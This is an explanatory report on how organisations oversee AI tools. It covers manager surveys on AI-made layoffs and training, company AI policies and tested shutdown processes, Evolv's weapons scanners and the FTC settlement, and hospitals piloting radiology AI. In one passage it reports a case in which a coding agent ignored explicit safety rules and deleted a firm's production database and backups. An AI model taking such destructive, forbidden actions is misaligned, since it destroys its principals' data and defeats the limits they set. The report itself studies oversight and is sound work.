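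The share without any training was 38% in the second poll, compared with 24% in 2025. These figures don't show that training declined, because the second poll left out smaller companies and asked specifically about personnel decisions.

In both polls, nearly all managers (91% in 2026) said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI, but a manager who has not reviewed a decision cannot disagree with it. Confidence appears to make review less likely. Among managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions, 80% had let it decide alone at least occasionally, compared with 14% of those who were not very confident. The poll did not test the tools or the managers, so the confident managers may have had better tools.

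### How far to trust the polls

The law firm Proskauer was sensibly cautious about the 2025 poll, beginning its comments with "If a recent survey is to be believed". Both websites used Pollfish, an online polling platform. Participants had to say that they were managers with direct reports, but neither website describes checking this or weighting the sample to resemble American managers as a whole. Both polls also required a household income of at least $75,000 and at least a two-year college degree, which excludes many supervisors in shops, warehouses and restaurants, where software often sets the shifts.

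Careless answers distort figures about rare behaviour most, for the same reason that a tool's alerts are mostly false when real cases are rare. If 2% of managers really let AI decide layoffs alone, and one respondent in ten clicked at random, saying yes half the time, the poll would report 6.8%, and nearly three-quarters of the yes answers would come from random clicking. The same carelessness would raise a true figure of 32% for formal training only to about 34%. The training figures are therefore more believable than those on unreviewed decisions. But this much carelessness could not turn 2% into 43%, so either some of these managers do follow AI's choices without review or many misunderstood the question.

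Some managers may have misunderstood the questions in the 2026 poll. In it, 59% said they used AI to help decide layoffs, and 43% said they had let it decide alone. If the 43% all belong to the first group, almost three in four managers who used AI for layoffs had at some point let it make the decision alone. That is hard to believe of companies with more than 500 staff, where a layoff normally goes through a human resources department and often a lawyer.

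The reporting adds further errors. A heading in the 2025 release reads that one in four managers have replaced direct reports with AI. In the text, 46% of those using AI to manage people had to assess whether it could replace a position, 57% of that group concluded that it could, and 43% went ahead. These figures match the heading only if the 43% is a share of those who concluded that AI could replace the position, since 0.57 × 0.43 is 24.5%. But that is a quarter of the managers who had to make the assessment, and about 7% of everyone surveyed. A career website has some reason to prefer the larger number, since worried employees are its likely customers and striking findings attract press coverage.

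Larger surveys of employers suggest that AI has had much less effect on staffing. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026, also finds that few firms give AI a major role in cutting staff. Neither source refutes the polls outright, because executives may not know how a team leader chose whom to lay off, and a firm can replace one position with AI while hiring for another.

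The polls and the OECD's survey of managers measure different things, so their figures cannot be combined to conclude, for example, that 90% of American firms use these tools while only a third train the people who operate them. The 90% refers to firms with any of 15 kinds of software, much of it not AI. The 32% refers to individual managers who already use AI, nearly always a chatbot, to make decisions about their staff. The two groups may have little in common, and their tools call for different kinds of oversight. A company can audit the scheduling program it bought, because it knows the program exists and can inspect its output, but it cannot audit a manager's private conversation with ChatGPT about whom to let go. Proskauer suspects that such use is more extensive than employers realise.

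## A 2026 survey of British managers on AI training and company policy

The Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a British professional body, asked managers about AI training and their companies' written rules on AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence; Real Leadership* (June 2026), draws on interviews with 13 experts and a poll of 1,019 working managers in the UK, conducted from 20 February to 9 March. CMI doesn't explain how it recruited the managers or whether it weighted their answers, so the sample may lean towards people who already follow its work. CMI also used generative AI throughout the research and doesn't say how anyone checked the results.

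Some questions went only to some of the managers, and two of the figures that matter most for judging AI tools have no stated base:

| | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know how to validate AI results | 19% | Not stated, probably all 1,019 |
| Very confident using agentic AI | 10% | All 1,019 |
| Rate their organisation's management training on AI as good or very good | 25% | 823 whose organisations use AI or plan to |
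| Have comprehensive AI usage policies at work | 27% | Not stated |
| Rate governance policies on AI risks, accuracy and accountability as good or very good | 37% | The same 823 |
| Rate metrics for the return and impact of AI projects as good or very good | 18% | The same 823 |

### Can managers check a tool's results?

The 19% appears among the barriers to managers' own use of AI, alongside a lack of training (38%) and distrust of AI outputs (24%). If managers picked these barriers from a list, the 19% includes only those who saw validation as an obstacle, so it is probably too low, like the OECD's figure for managers who cannot follow a tool's logic. "Validate" could also mean anything from looking up a chatbot's claim to comparing a hiring tool's rankings with how recruits later performed.

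Ten percent of managers were very confident using AI agents, and another 30% were somewhat confident. CMI contrasts the 10% with the 26% who were very confident using generative AI, and concludes that confidence falls as tools become more complex. Familiarity is a better explanation, because most managers have probably tried a chatbot and far fewer have knowingly used the other kinds of AI. The survey covered three more kinds, and no more than 13% of managers were very confident with any of them. One was AI embedded in software that managers already use, which is not especially advanced. Another was predictive or analytical AI, the category closest to software that forecasts customer numbers or ranks applicants.

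Low confidence with agents may also be good judgement in managers who know how badly agents can fail. CMI describes a case in which a coding agent, despite explicit safety rules, deleted the whole production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses.

The low ratings for training and metrics are harder to interpret, because CMI publishes only the top two grades. The 75% who did not rate their management training as good may include many who thought it adequate or had no opinion. The text also describes the 18% as managers who "report having clear metrics", although the question was about how good the metrics were. The metrics concern return on investment and impact. A hiring tool that halves recruiters' hours would show an excellent return even if it rejected the best applicants, so some of the 18% may have no measure of how often their tools are wrong.

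### An institute with courses to sell

CMI launched a suite of AI qualifications alongside the survey, and the report calls a formal qualification "a key solution" to the problems it describes. *Five insights on managers’ role in AI adoption* (2026), a CMI article promoting the report, also presents training as the remedy. Low scores help to sell such courses, and the report makes some of the figures look worse than they should.

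CMI describes a "say-do gap" among senior leaders, which is 11 points when both answers are counted the same way. In the survey, 64% of managers strongly or somewhat agree that their leaders encourage staff to experiment with AI, and 53% strongly or somewhat agree that those leaders experiment themselves. CMI instead compares the 64% with the 13% who strongly agree that their leaders experiment, a gap of 51 points. The report also says 26% of managers see "no gains at all" from AI, but its chart shows 10% who noticed no gains and 15% who said it was too early to know.

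CMI calls the lack of training the root cause of slow AI adoption. Its best evidence is that 32% of managers at high-performing organisations rate their AI management training as good, compared with 3% at poorly performing ones. But the same managers rated both the training and their organisation's performance, and someone unhappy with their employer is likely to rate both low. Successful companies can also afford more training.

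Managers most often requested basic technical training (52%), ahead of training in AI management and leadership (47%). Yet CMI describes its new qualifications as 80% management and leadership and 20% technical skills. The report recommends that managers learn to recognise facts invented by AI and understand confidence scores, which would help with oversight. The survey did not test whether any course teaches these skills well.

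### What a written policy can do for oversight

Suppose the scheduling program from the earlier example rosters only two people on a Saturday, leaving the shop short of staff. An AI policy can help only if the retail chain has one and the shop manager knows what is in it. The policy must also make clear whether she may change the rota or stop using the program, and stopping it must work in practice. Surveys that count policies measure only whether a company has one.

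Policies are becoming more common. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide in 2026. According to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. So many managers outside CMI's 27% may still have a limited policy to guide them. ISACA also sells AI credentials, and its respondents work in organisations that employ digital risk specialists, which probably have a policy more often than most.

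Many company AI policies include little about checking whether an AI's output is right. Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, interviewed managers at 11 software companies in Europe and India. Three had a formal document and one put its rules in the chatbot's terms and conditions, but most announced their policy only in person or by email, often as a single instruction not to share confidential information. All the policies restricted what data staff could give a chatbot. Most of the companies also stressed reviewing AI-written code, especially those that ran their own models. A shop manager could follow a confidentiality rule and still approve bad rotas produced by an AI tool. Permission to use a tool does even less for oversight. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) uses a Hamburg labour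 court case to argue that authorising ChatGPT does not let an employer oversee how staff use it.

### Staff who don't know the rules

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at a software organisation between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people who answered a question about AI policy, 41 were not aware of any, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. Frequent users were little better informed. Of the 36 people who used AI most, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear on its details, compared with 28 of the other 29.

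It is unclear whether the organisation had a policy. The 41 were right if it had none, but otherwise nearly two-thirds of the people interviewed had missed it. One colleague conducted every interview, with staff who were available and willing to talk. The answer options also left no place for someone who knew the policy and ignored it, so more than six people may have known the rules and fewer than six may have followed them. Of ten people asked separately whether AI could act without human approval, four were unsure.

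Larger surveys also point to poor awareness. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The full results, in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), show that 56% said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Some of their employers surely had rules they didn't know about. Two of the companies that Khojah and colleagues studied had found that developers overlook a policy stored on an intranet, so they made staff read the policy in the chatbot before using the tool.

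People can also read a policy and misunderstand it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) compared what clients meant by their AI policies with what freelancers thought they meant, and found that freelancers systematically misread them. Common phrases included "using AI with common sense" and "human judgment". For the Saturday rota, "human judgment" could mean glancing at it before approving it or rebuilding it from last year's sales.

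### Who may stop the tool, and has anyone tried?

Many organisations have not settled who is responsible for their AI. Among CMI's managers, only 29% gave their organisation a good rating for defined ownership of AI projects. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) found that 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, while 28% named the board or executives. A board may be responsible for a bad scheduling program, but it cannot fix one shop's rota on a Friday evening, so a policy should name someone who can act in time, both to overrule a single recommendation and to take the whole tool out of use.

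Formal permission may still not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override a system and that their careers not suffer for it. If the chain ranks its shop managers by how closely they keep to the program's staffing levels, a manager who adds a third person on Saturday will get a lower appraisal.

Few organisations regularly test their ability to stop AI. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Since 38% said their organisation had a comprehensive policy, at most about a third of that group could also have had a regularly tested process. The true share with a tested process may be higher than 12%, because 39% of respondents did not know whether a documented process existed. Excluding them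 would raise the figure to about 20%.

When ISACA asked how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour and 7% said it would take longer. At least 20% of all respondents therefore expected to halt a system within an hour without a documented process that their organisation regularly tests. Their estimates may be right, but regular tests have not confirmed them. In its release on the 681 European respondents, ISACA (2026) draws too strong a conclusion. It suggests that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations, because only 21% said they could halt one within that time. But 59% didn't know, and an auditor may not know what the operations team can do.

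The retail chain could run a simple test by turning off the scheduling program for a day and seeing whether shop managers can still produce a workable rota. This would show whether the off switch works, whether people know who may use it, and whether anyone still remembers how to schedule by hand, but not whether managers notice when the program is wrong. A security incident may set off an alarm, but a forecast that slowly gets worse usually does not, and no one will switch off a tool that seems to be working, even if the switch has been well tested.

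Routine approval has a similar weakness. In ISACA's poll, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, but approving an action can take one click. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises organisations to check how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so and how long they spend. It adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign, so someone also has to read a sample of the cases.

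### Does a policy help people catch errors?

No published study seems to have measured whether a company's AI policy makes its staff better at catching a tool's mistakes. The closest survey evidence comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which modelled what predicts "critical engagement" with AI, such as verifying its output. Responsible-AI governance, which included policies, monitoring and named accountability, had a coefficient of .11, compared with .41 for AI literacy. Trust in AI at work had a coefficient of −.24, so people who trusted it more reported scrutinising it less. The link with governance is weak and relies on employees' own accounts of their employers and their habits. Careful people may also be more likely to notice that a policy exists.

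The same survey shows why self-reports cannot settle the matter. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often they used it. Lockey and Gillespie, two of the study's researchers, nevertheless write in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025) that AI literacy and training are associated with fewer errors. Training might lead people to take more risks or only make them better at recognising their own lapses.

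Other studies are related but measure something else. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) compared 103 people whose employers had a ChatGPT policy with 121 whose employers had none, but it examined how they thought about privacy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on AI errors, including some that varied disclaimers, explanations or descriptions of the AI's accuracy. Other experiments have tested whether holding people accountable for their decisions makes them check a machine more carefully, but accountability is only one part of a policy.

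*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers categorised images using AI recommendations. Some knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI. They relied on it 14% less than the others (about 26% compared with 30.5%) and gave fewer correct answers. A workplace policy that makes staff wary of AI could similarly lead them to reject good advice along with the bad.

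A study of policy would therefore have to count both the wrong recommendations managers accept and the good ones they reject, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for any test of oversight. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Before the policy, managers catch 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and reject 4 of the 80 good ones. Afterwards, they catch 12 wrong recommendations but reject 20 good ones. They now catch 60% of the errors instead of 40%, but if every rejected good recommendation leads to a bad decision, bad decisions rise from 16 to 28.

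Confidence would be a poor substitute for these counts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A company policy could be tested in the same way as the OECD's measures, by introducing it at some sites before others and choosing the first sites at random. Managers at all the sites would review the same realistic cases before and after the introduction, without knowing which contained errors. The researchers would also need to ask managers what they remembered of the policy, since it could fail because the rules were useless or because nobody had read them. If the policy was introduced alongside a course, another group would need to take the course alone. When a manager spotted an error, the researchers should record whether the bad recommendation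 was stopped.

Such a study would be affordable for a large employer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of faulty cases in each group. Judgements by the same manager are not independent, because some people are better at catching errors. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, researchers would need about 110 managers per group, each reviewing ten faulty cases mixed in with sound ones. Managers at the same site also tend to resemble each other, so a trial that assigned whole sites would need more managers.

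## Evolv's weapons scanners and what a sales demonstration leaves out

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that look for weapons without making people empty their pockets. Its main product, Evolv Express, resembles a metal detector. Sensors collect data on each person, and software compares the data with stored "signatures" of weapons. If it finds a match, a guard sees a box on a screen around where the object seems to be. By late 2024, more than 800 American schools had Express scanners, and schools made up half of Evolv's business. Hospitals and stadiums use them too.

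### What Evolv promised and what buyers saw

Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, repeatedly claimed that the scanners could recognise every gun and bomb in existence, along with "all the large tactical knives", as The Intercept reported in *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). At an investor conference in June 2022, he said they would have caught the gunman who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. "We won't miss it," he added. The gunman had started firing before he entered the building, so a scanner at the door would have been too late.

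Hospitals heard more about speed. Fox's *Northwell Health adds advanced weapons detection* presents the scanners at three New York hospitals as a way to find weapons without slow lines at the entrance.

In 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools in Kentucky considered spending $17 million on the system. Staff visited districts that already used it, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS is poised to spend $17 million on AI weapons detection* (2023). They told the school board that one of those districts, Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina, had found 30 guns in one school year and only three in the next, after installing Express. A board member called this "a pretty impressive reduction" and gave the purchase tentative approval. But the scanner had found only one of the three guns. Students may have stopped bringing guns, but the count would also fall if staff came to rely on a scanner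 that missed guns they used to find themselves. Visitors can't tell which explanation is right, because nobody at the schools knows how many guns students bring.

Evolv's co-founder, Anil Chitkara, told Louisville Public Media that the company's "best proof point" was its total for 2022, when it screened 350 million people and detected 176,000 weapons. That is about one weapon for every 2,000 people, but these figures don't measure the scanners' sensitivity, because nobody counted the weapons they missed. The total would be the same whether the scanners caught 99% of weapons and missed about 1,800, or caught half and missed 176,000.

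### An outside test that Evolv helped to design

A buyer who wanted a second opinion could read a March 2022 report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. Evaluators had tried out Express in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021 and given it an average of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised this as validation by a "fully independent" third party.

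IPVM, a firm that tests security equipment without taking vendors' money, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test and based *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* on them. Evolv had paid for the test, which two people familiar with such work estimated cost about $20,000. It had also drafted the criteria it was scored on, and its executives reviewed at least 14 drafts of the test report. When the list of criteria looked short, an NCS4 director invited Evolv to "showcase anything you find yourself frequenting during demos".

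The unpublished version was much less flattering. IPVM found that Express detected 53% of knives overall and missed some of them every time, although the evaluators had set it to one of its highest sensitivity levels. It detected 92% of micro-compact pistols, a popular kind of small handgun. The public version omits the separate results for knives and small pistols, as well as the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers".

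Averaging in the public report hid these failures. The report gave eight tests of metal weapons a single average score of 2.7. Knives had scored 1.3, so if all eight tests counted equally, the other seven averaged 2.9. The overall score gave full weight to trivial items, such as whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. On a card with 20 equally weighted items, a scanner with full marks on 19 and zero on knives would average 2.85, slightly more than Express received. Averaging can also hide problems in an audit of hiring software.

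The evaluators also didn't test the scanners with laptops, umbrellas and other large harmless objects. An early draft warned that these "will produce false alerts", and an Evolv vice president changed "will" to "may".

NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback, that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments, and that NCS4 had not edited individual ratings. It added that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with Evolv's advertising. Evolv said it had never requested changes to scores, but its marketing chief had asked whether NCS4 could delete one.

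Evolv's main defence is that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. This has some merit, since a list of knives the scanner misses would help someone trying to carry one through. Evolv also said that customers and prospective buyers could read the private report if they signed a confidentiality agreement. But secrecy does not justify advertising that a scanner finds every weapon, and a buyer reassured by a score of 2.84 had little reason to ask for another version of the report.

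### What the scanners missed and what they flagged

In 2022, Utica City School District in New York State spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools. That October, a police officer walked through one twice with his service revolver without setting it off, The Intercept reported. The school contacted Evolv and was advised to raise the sensitivity to the highest level. The scanner then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On 31 October, a student carried a knife more than nine inches long into Proctor High School and stabbed another student. The district replaced the scanners there with ten metal detectors, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. Staff at the district's other schools later found three more knives because people reported them, and the students carrying them said they had walked straight through the scanners.

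The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gives a different order of events. It says officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false alarm rate then reached 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. The 50% almost certainly refers to people scanned, because a scanner with only half its alarms false would be remarkably accurate. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners raised 250 false alarms for every real hit, so only 0.4% of alarms were correct. In a school of 1,000 students, doubling a 25% false alarm rate means 500 searches each morning instead of 250. At 30 seconds each, 500 searches would take more than four hours of staff time.

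Schools may search less carefully when alarms hold up students. In Hemet, California, where false alarms slowed entry, an Evolv manager advised staff to clear the threat without working out what had set off the alarm, and not to send students through again unless necessary. This gets students to class on time but makes it easier to dismiss a real alarm.

The scanners do find weapons. One detected a handgun on a student at a high school in Guilford, North Carolina, in January 2023. The school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million and reported that its scanners had found five knives and repeatedly set off alarms for laptops, according to NBC Chicago.

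New York City has published or released counts from two trials of Evolv scanners. Mayor Eric Adams demonstrated a scanner at a Manhattan subway station in March 2024 and said he was hearing from hospitals, among others, that the technology was living up to expectations. But the city already had poor results from Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) gives the figures, which the news site obtained through a records request. In July, Adams launched a 30-day pilot in the subway, again with a scanner on display (Offenhartz, 2024, *New Yorkers immediately protest new AI-based weapons detectors on subways*). The subway results below come from ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

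| | Jacobi hospital, seven months in 2022 | Subway, 30 days in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| Alarms | about 51,000 | 130 |
| False alarms | about 43,800 | 118 |
| Alarms for police officers | 7,027 | not reported |
| Guns found on others | 24 | 0 |
| Knives found on others | 139 | 12 |
| Other possible threats | 132 | not reported |

At Jacobi, fewer than 0.6% of alarms led to a weapon or other possible threat on someone who was not a police officer, and staff dealt with more than 2,000 alarms for each gun. In the subway, about 9% of alarms were for knives, but the police would not say whether these were illegal blades or permitted pocket knives. About 23% of unarmed people set off an alarm at Jacobi, compared with about 4% in the subway. The difference could be due to a lower sensitivity setting in the subway or to what people were carrying. Hell Gate could not establish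 the setting at Jacobi, so the lower subway rate doesn't show that the scanners improved.

The subway pilot found no guns, which is poor evidence about the scanner either way, because there may have been none to find. Adams nevertheless called the pilot "very impressive", according to a newspaper story on ArcaMax, while the Legal Aid Society called it "objectively a failure". The false alarm rate is more informative. At 4.29%, scanning four million riders a day would produce about 170,000 false alarms. George had told investors in March that subways were not "a good use-case for us".

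### The FTC settlement and the position in 2026

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptive marketing. According to the complaint, Evolv falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, and told buyers that it would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC also noted that Evolv now advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it competed with.

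Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal court approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

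Evolv's interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, told the BBC that the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The settlement included no payment and did not stop Evolv from selling scanners, but the disputed language described what the scanners could do, which is what schools thought they were paying for. Evolv had already softened some of that language. It promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" that November and "safer zones" a year later, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Evolv said it deeply regretted any confusion its past statements had caused.

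The order let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more scanners over 45 days after first using them. The reasoning was presumably that these customers had seen enough to judge the scanners for themselves. A 30-day pilot would reveal false alarms, but if nobody brought in a knife, the school would not learn how often the scanners miss them. FTC commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak disagreed about the remedy. Ferguson argued that threatening to enforce contracts won through misrepresentation could count as continuing deception, while Holyoak objected that the order "rewrites existing contracts".

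The ban on unsupported claims is permanent, and Evolv must notify the FTC of relevant corporate changes until December 2034. The 60-day period for cancelling has ended. Many customers stayed after the settlement, and NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes high satisfaction among schools and venues, including Disney and football stadiums. The Granite School District in Utah told KSL that the scanners had been an "effective deterrent". Satisfied customers may be right about deterrence, but they would not know if the scanners missed a weapon that then stayed in a bag all day.

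### Why a clean demonstration proves so little

Suppose a scanner misses a fraction p of the weapons that people carry through it. If a buyer draws n of those weapons at random and tests each once, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, known as the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

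| Trials without a miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So 20 clean trials, which would make a long and impressive demonstration, still allow for a scanner that misses one weapon in seven.

If the seller chooses the test objects instead of drawing them at random, successful trials put no limit on how often the scanner misses other weapons. A scanner that always catches full-size pistols and never catches knives will pass 2,000 demonstrations with a full-size pistol. But a single missed revolver would disprove a claim that the scanner finds every gun.

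Prepared conditions also raise the success rate. In the NCS4 test, Express detected every micro-compact pistol until the evaluators added "additional rigors", which they did not explain. The overall detection rate was 92%, so the rate under the harder conditions must have been lower. A salesperson walking through alone at a steady pace is also much easier to screen than a student carrying a laptop and a metal water bottle in a crowd.

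The same applies to harmless objects. At Jacobi's false alarm rate, the chance that 20 randomly chosen unarmed visitors would all pass without an alarm is about 0.5%. A buyer who sees 20 people walk through without an alarm should ask whether they emptied their pockets first and what the sensitivity setting was. A seller can show the scanner catching weapons at a high setting and ignoring keys at a low one. Both demonstrations would be real, but the buyer has to use one setting at a time and may never get both results together.

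The buyer also needs to know how many attempts the seller made. A scanner that misses one weapon in four would still catch five in a row about 24% of the time. A seller who filmed ten runs of five would have a 93% chance of getting at least one perfect run for the sales video.

### What a buyer should ask for instead

Hospitals have checked AI tools on their own patients, and a school district can similarly test scanners at its own entrances. It could work with the police to list the weapons it is worried about, including knives students have brought in, then randomly choose which weapon each tester carries, where on the body or in which bag, and when. Officers could run the trials with disabled weapons on a day without students, and the guards should not know who is armed. The district would need to count false alarms separately, on ordinary school mornings when students carry their usual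 belongings.

Both parts should use the same sensitivity setting, and the district should write that setting into the contract. Somebody who doesn't work for the seller should record every attempt, including any the seller wants to disregard.

Each type of weapon should have its own trials and results, because a perfect record with pistols doesn't show how well a scanner detects knives. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner misses no more than about 5% of knives, the district needs 59 random trials without a miss. If the scanner misses one knife, the district needs 93 trials in total, and if it misses two, 124.

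Running an ordinary metal detector over the same testers and students would also help. Experts told Louisville Public Media that Evolv's system costs at least five times as much as traditional detectors, so the district needs to know what the extra money buys. The comparison should include wages. Granite's four-year scanner lease cost $280,000, but the security staff who run the scanners cost $250,000 a year, more than three-quarters of the total over the lease.

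Sellers may refuse such a test. Evolv did not allow IPVM to test its system, according to IPVM's Donald Maye. But a school district has more leverage than a trade publication because it can decline to sign a contract.

A shortage of time and staff may be a bigger obstacle. *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) reports a survey of 123 senior business leaders. A third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools, and roughly 70% did not measure AI's impact. The sample is small and Yen invests in companies that sell to such buyers, but the problem is believable. Several districts considering the same scanner could share the cost of one good test.

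### Do promised gains change managers' plans?

An experiment published by the Melbourne Institute suggests that general claims about AI's benefits have little effect on most managers' plans. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through an online panel. Each watched one of three randomly assigned videos, about two minutes long. One summarised research on AI's productivity gains, another evidence that AI could displace workers, and the control gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to adopt or expand AI in their teams, and whether they would advocate using more of it.

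On average, the video about productivity gains had no significant effect on adoption plans. The researchers could rule out average effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on any of their main measures. They say this is because most managers were already convinced. Before watching anything, about 70% expected their team to use more AI over the coming year, and over 76% saw its effect on their team's work as at least moderately positive.

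The exception was managers whose teams rarely used AI. The productivity video raised their willingness to advocate for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations. The effect was modest, but these managers had little experience of their own to compare with a seller's promises.

The video about job losses had a much larger effect. It lowered both plans to adopt AI and advocacy for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which means about two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. They also planned to hire less, which is odd if they saw AI mainly as a replacement for workers. Merritt and colleagues suggest that general uncertainty may have made them more cautious about both adopting AI and hiring.

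The researchers measured intentions minutes after a video and did not follow up on what anyone bought. The managers also did not watch a particular product at work, which may be more persuasive than a summary of research. A closer test would show every manager the same flawless demonstration, but tell only half who chose the objects and how many attempts the seller made. All the managers would then estimate how often the tool fails and decide whether to buy it.

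## Hospitals that tested purchased AI tools on their own patients

A hospital has records of what happened to its patients after a tool assessed them, so it can test the tool on its own cases instead of trusting the seller's figures or a demonstration on cases the seller chose. One American radiology department tested five tools this way in 2019. Other hospitals have tested software from Epic Systems that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both cases the early results fell well short of what the developers had reported, and the search for an explanation led to the ground truth, meaning the answers treated as correct when a tool is trained or tested.

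### Five radiology tools at one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows managers at a large hospital, which it calls Urbanside, as they decide whether to adopt five AI tools that analyse medical images. Over 11 months, the researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 formal interviews. The 23 managers had medical training and most still read scans daily or weekly, so they understood the work the tools were meant to do far better than most software buyers would.

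Only the breast ultrasound tool came from a commercial vendor. Two others were open-source programs, and two came from research groups, one of them connected to Urbanside.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developer's ground truth | Urbanside's ground truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Continued |
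| Estimating bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Continued |
| Moving urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.90–0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Continued |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |
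| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |

The brain tumour figures measure how far the tool's outlines overlapped with the experts', and the rest are AUCs.

The managers started with these numbers. Radiologists had used AUC for decades to judge imaging equipment, and the managers expected a tool with a score near 1 to give near-perfect diagnoses. They paid particular attention to claims that a tool beat human experts, as the mammogram tool reportedly did by 0.11.

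The managers then checked who had supplied the ground truth, including the number of experts, their qualifications and their years of experience. One manager said the bone age tool would seem more trustworthy if experienced paediatric radiologists had supplied the answers rather than college students. At this stage, the managers were satisfied with good credentials and did not yet ask how the experts had reached their answers or whether anyone could confirm them.

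The department then piloted each tool on its own cases and chose its own experts to supply the reference answers. The managers also adjusted the chest X-ray tool to label an enlarged heart "normal" instead of "abnormal", which changed how many patients went to the front of the queue.

All five tools fell short of expectations in the pilots. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the pilots, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

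To explain the conflict, the managers examined the ground truth again, more closely. Radiologists normally compare a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and regard skipping this step as malpractice. But the experts in the mammogram tool's study had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted them to have the same information as the tool.

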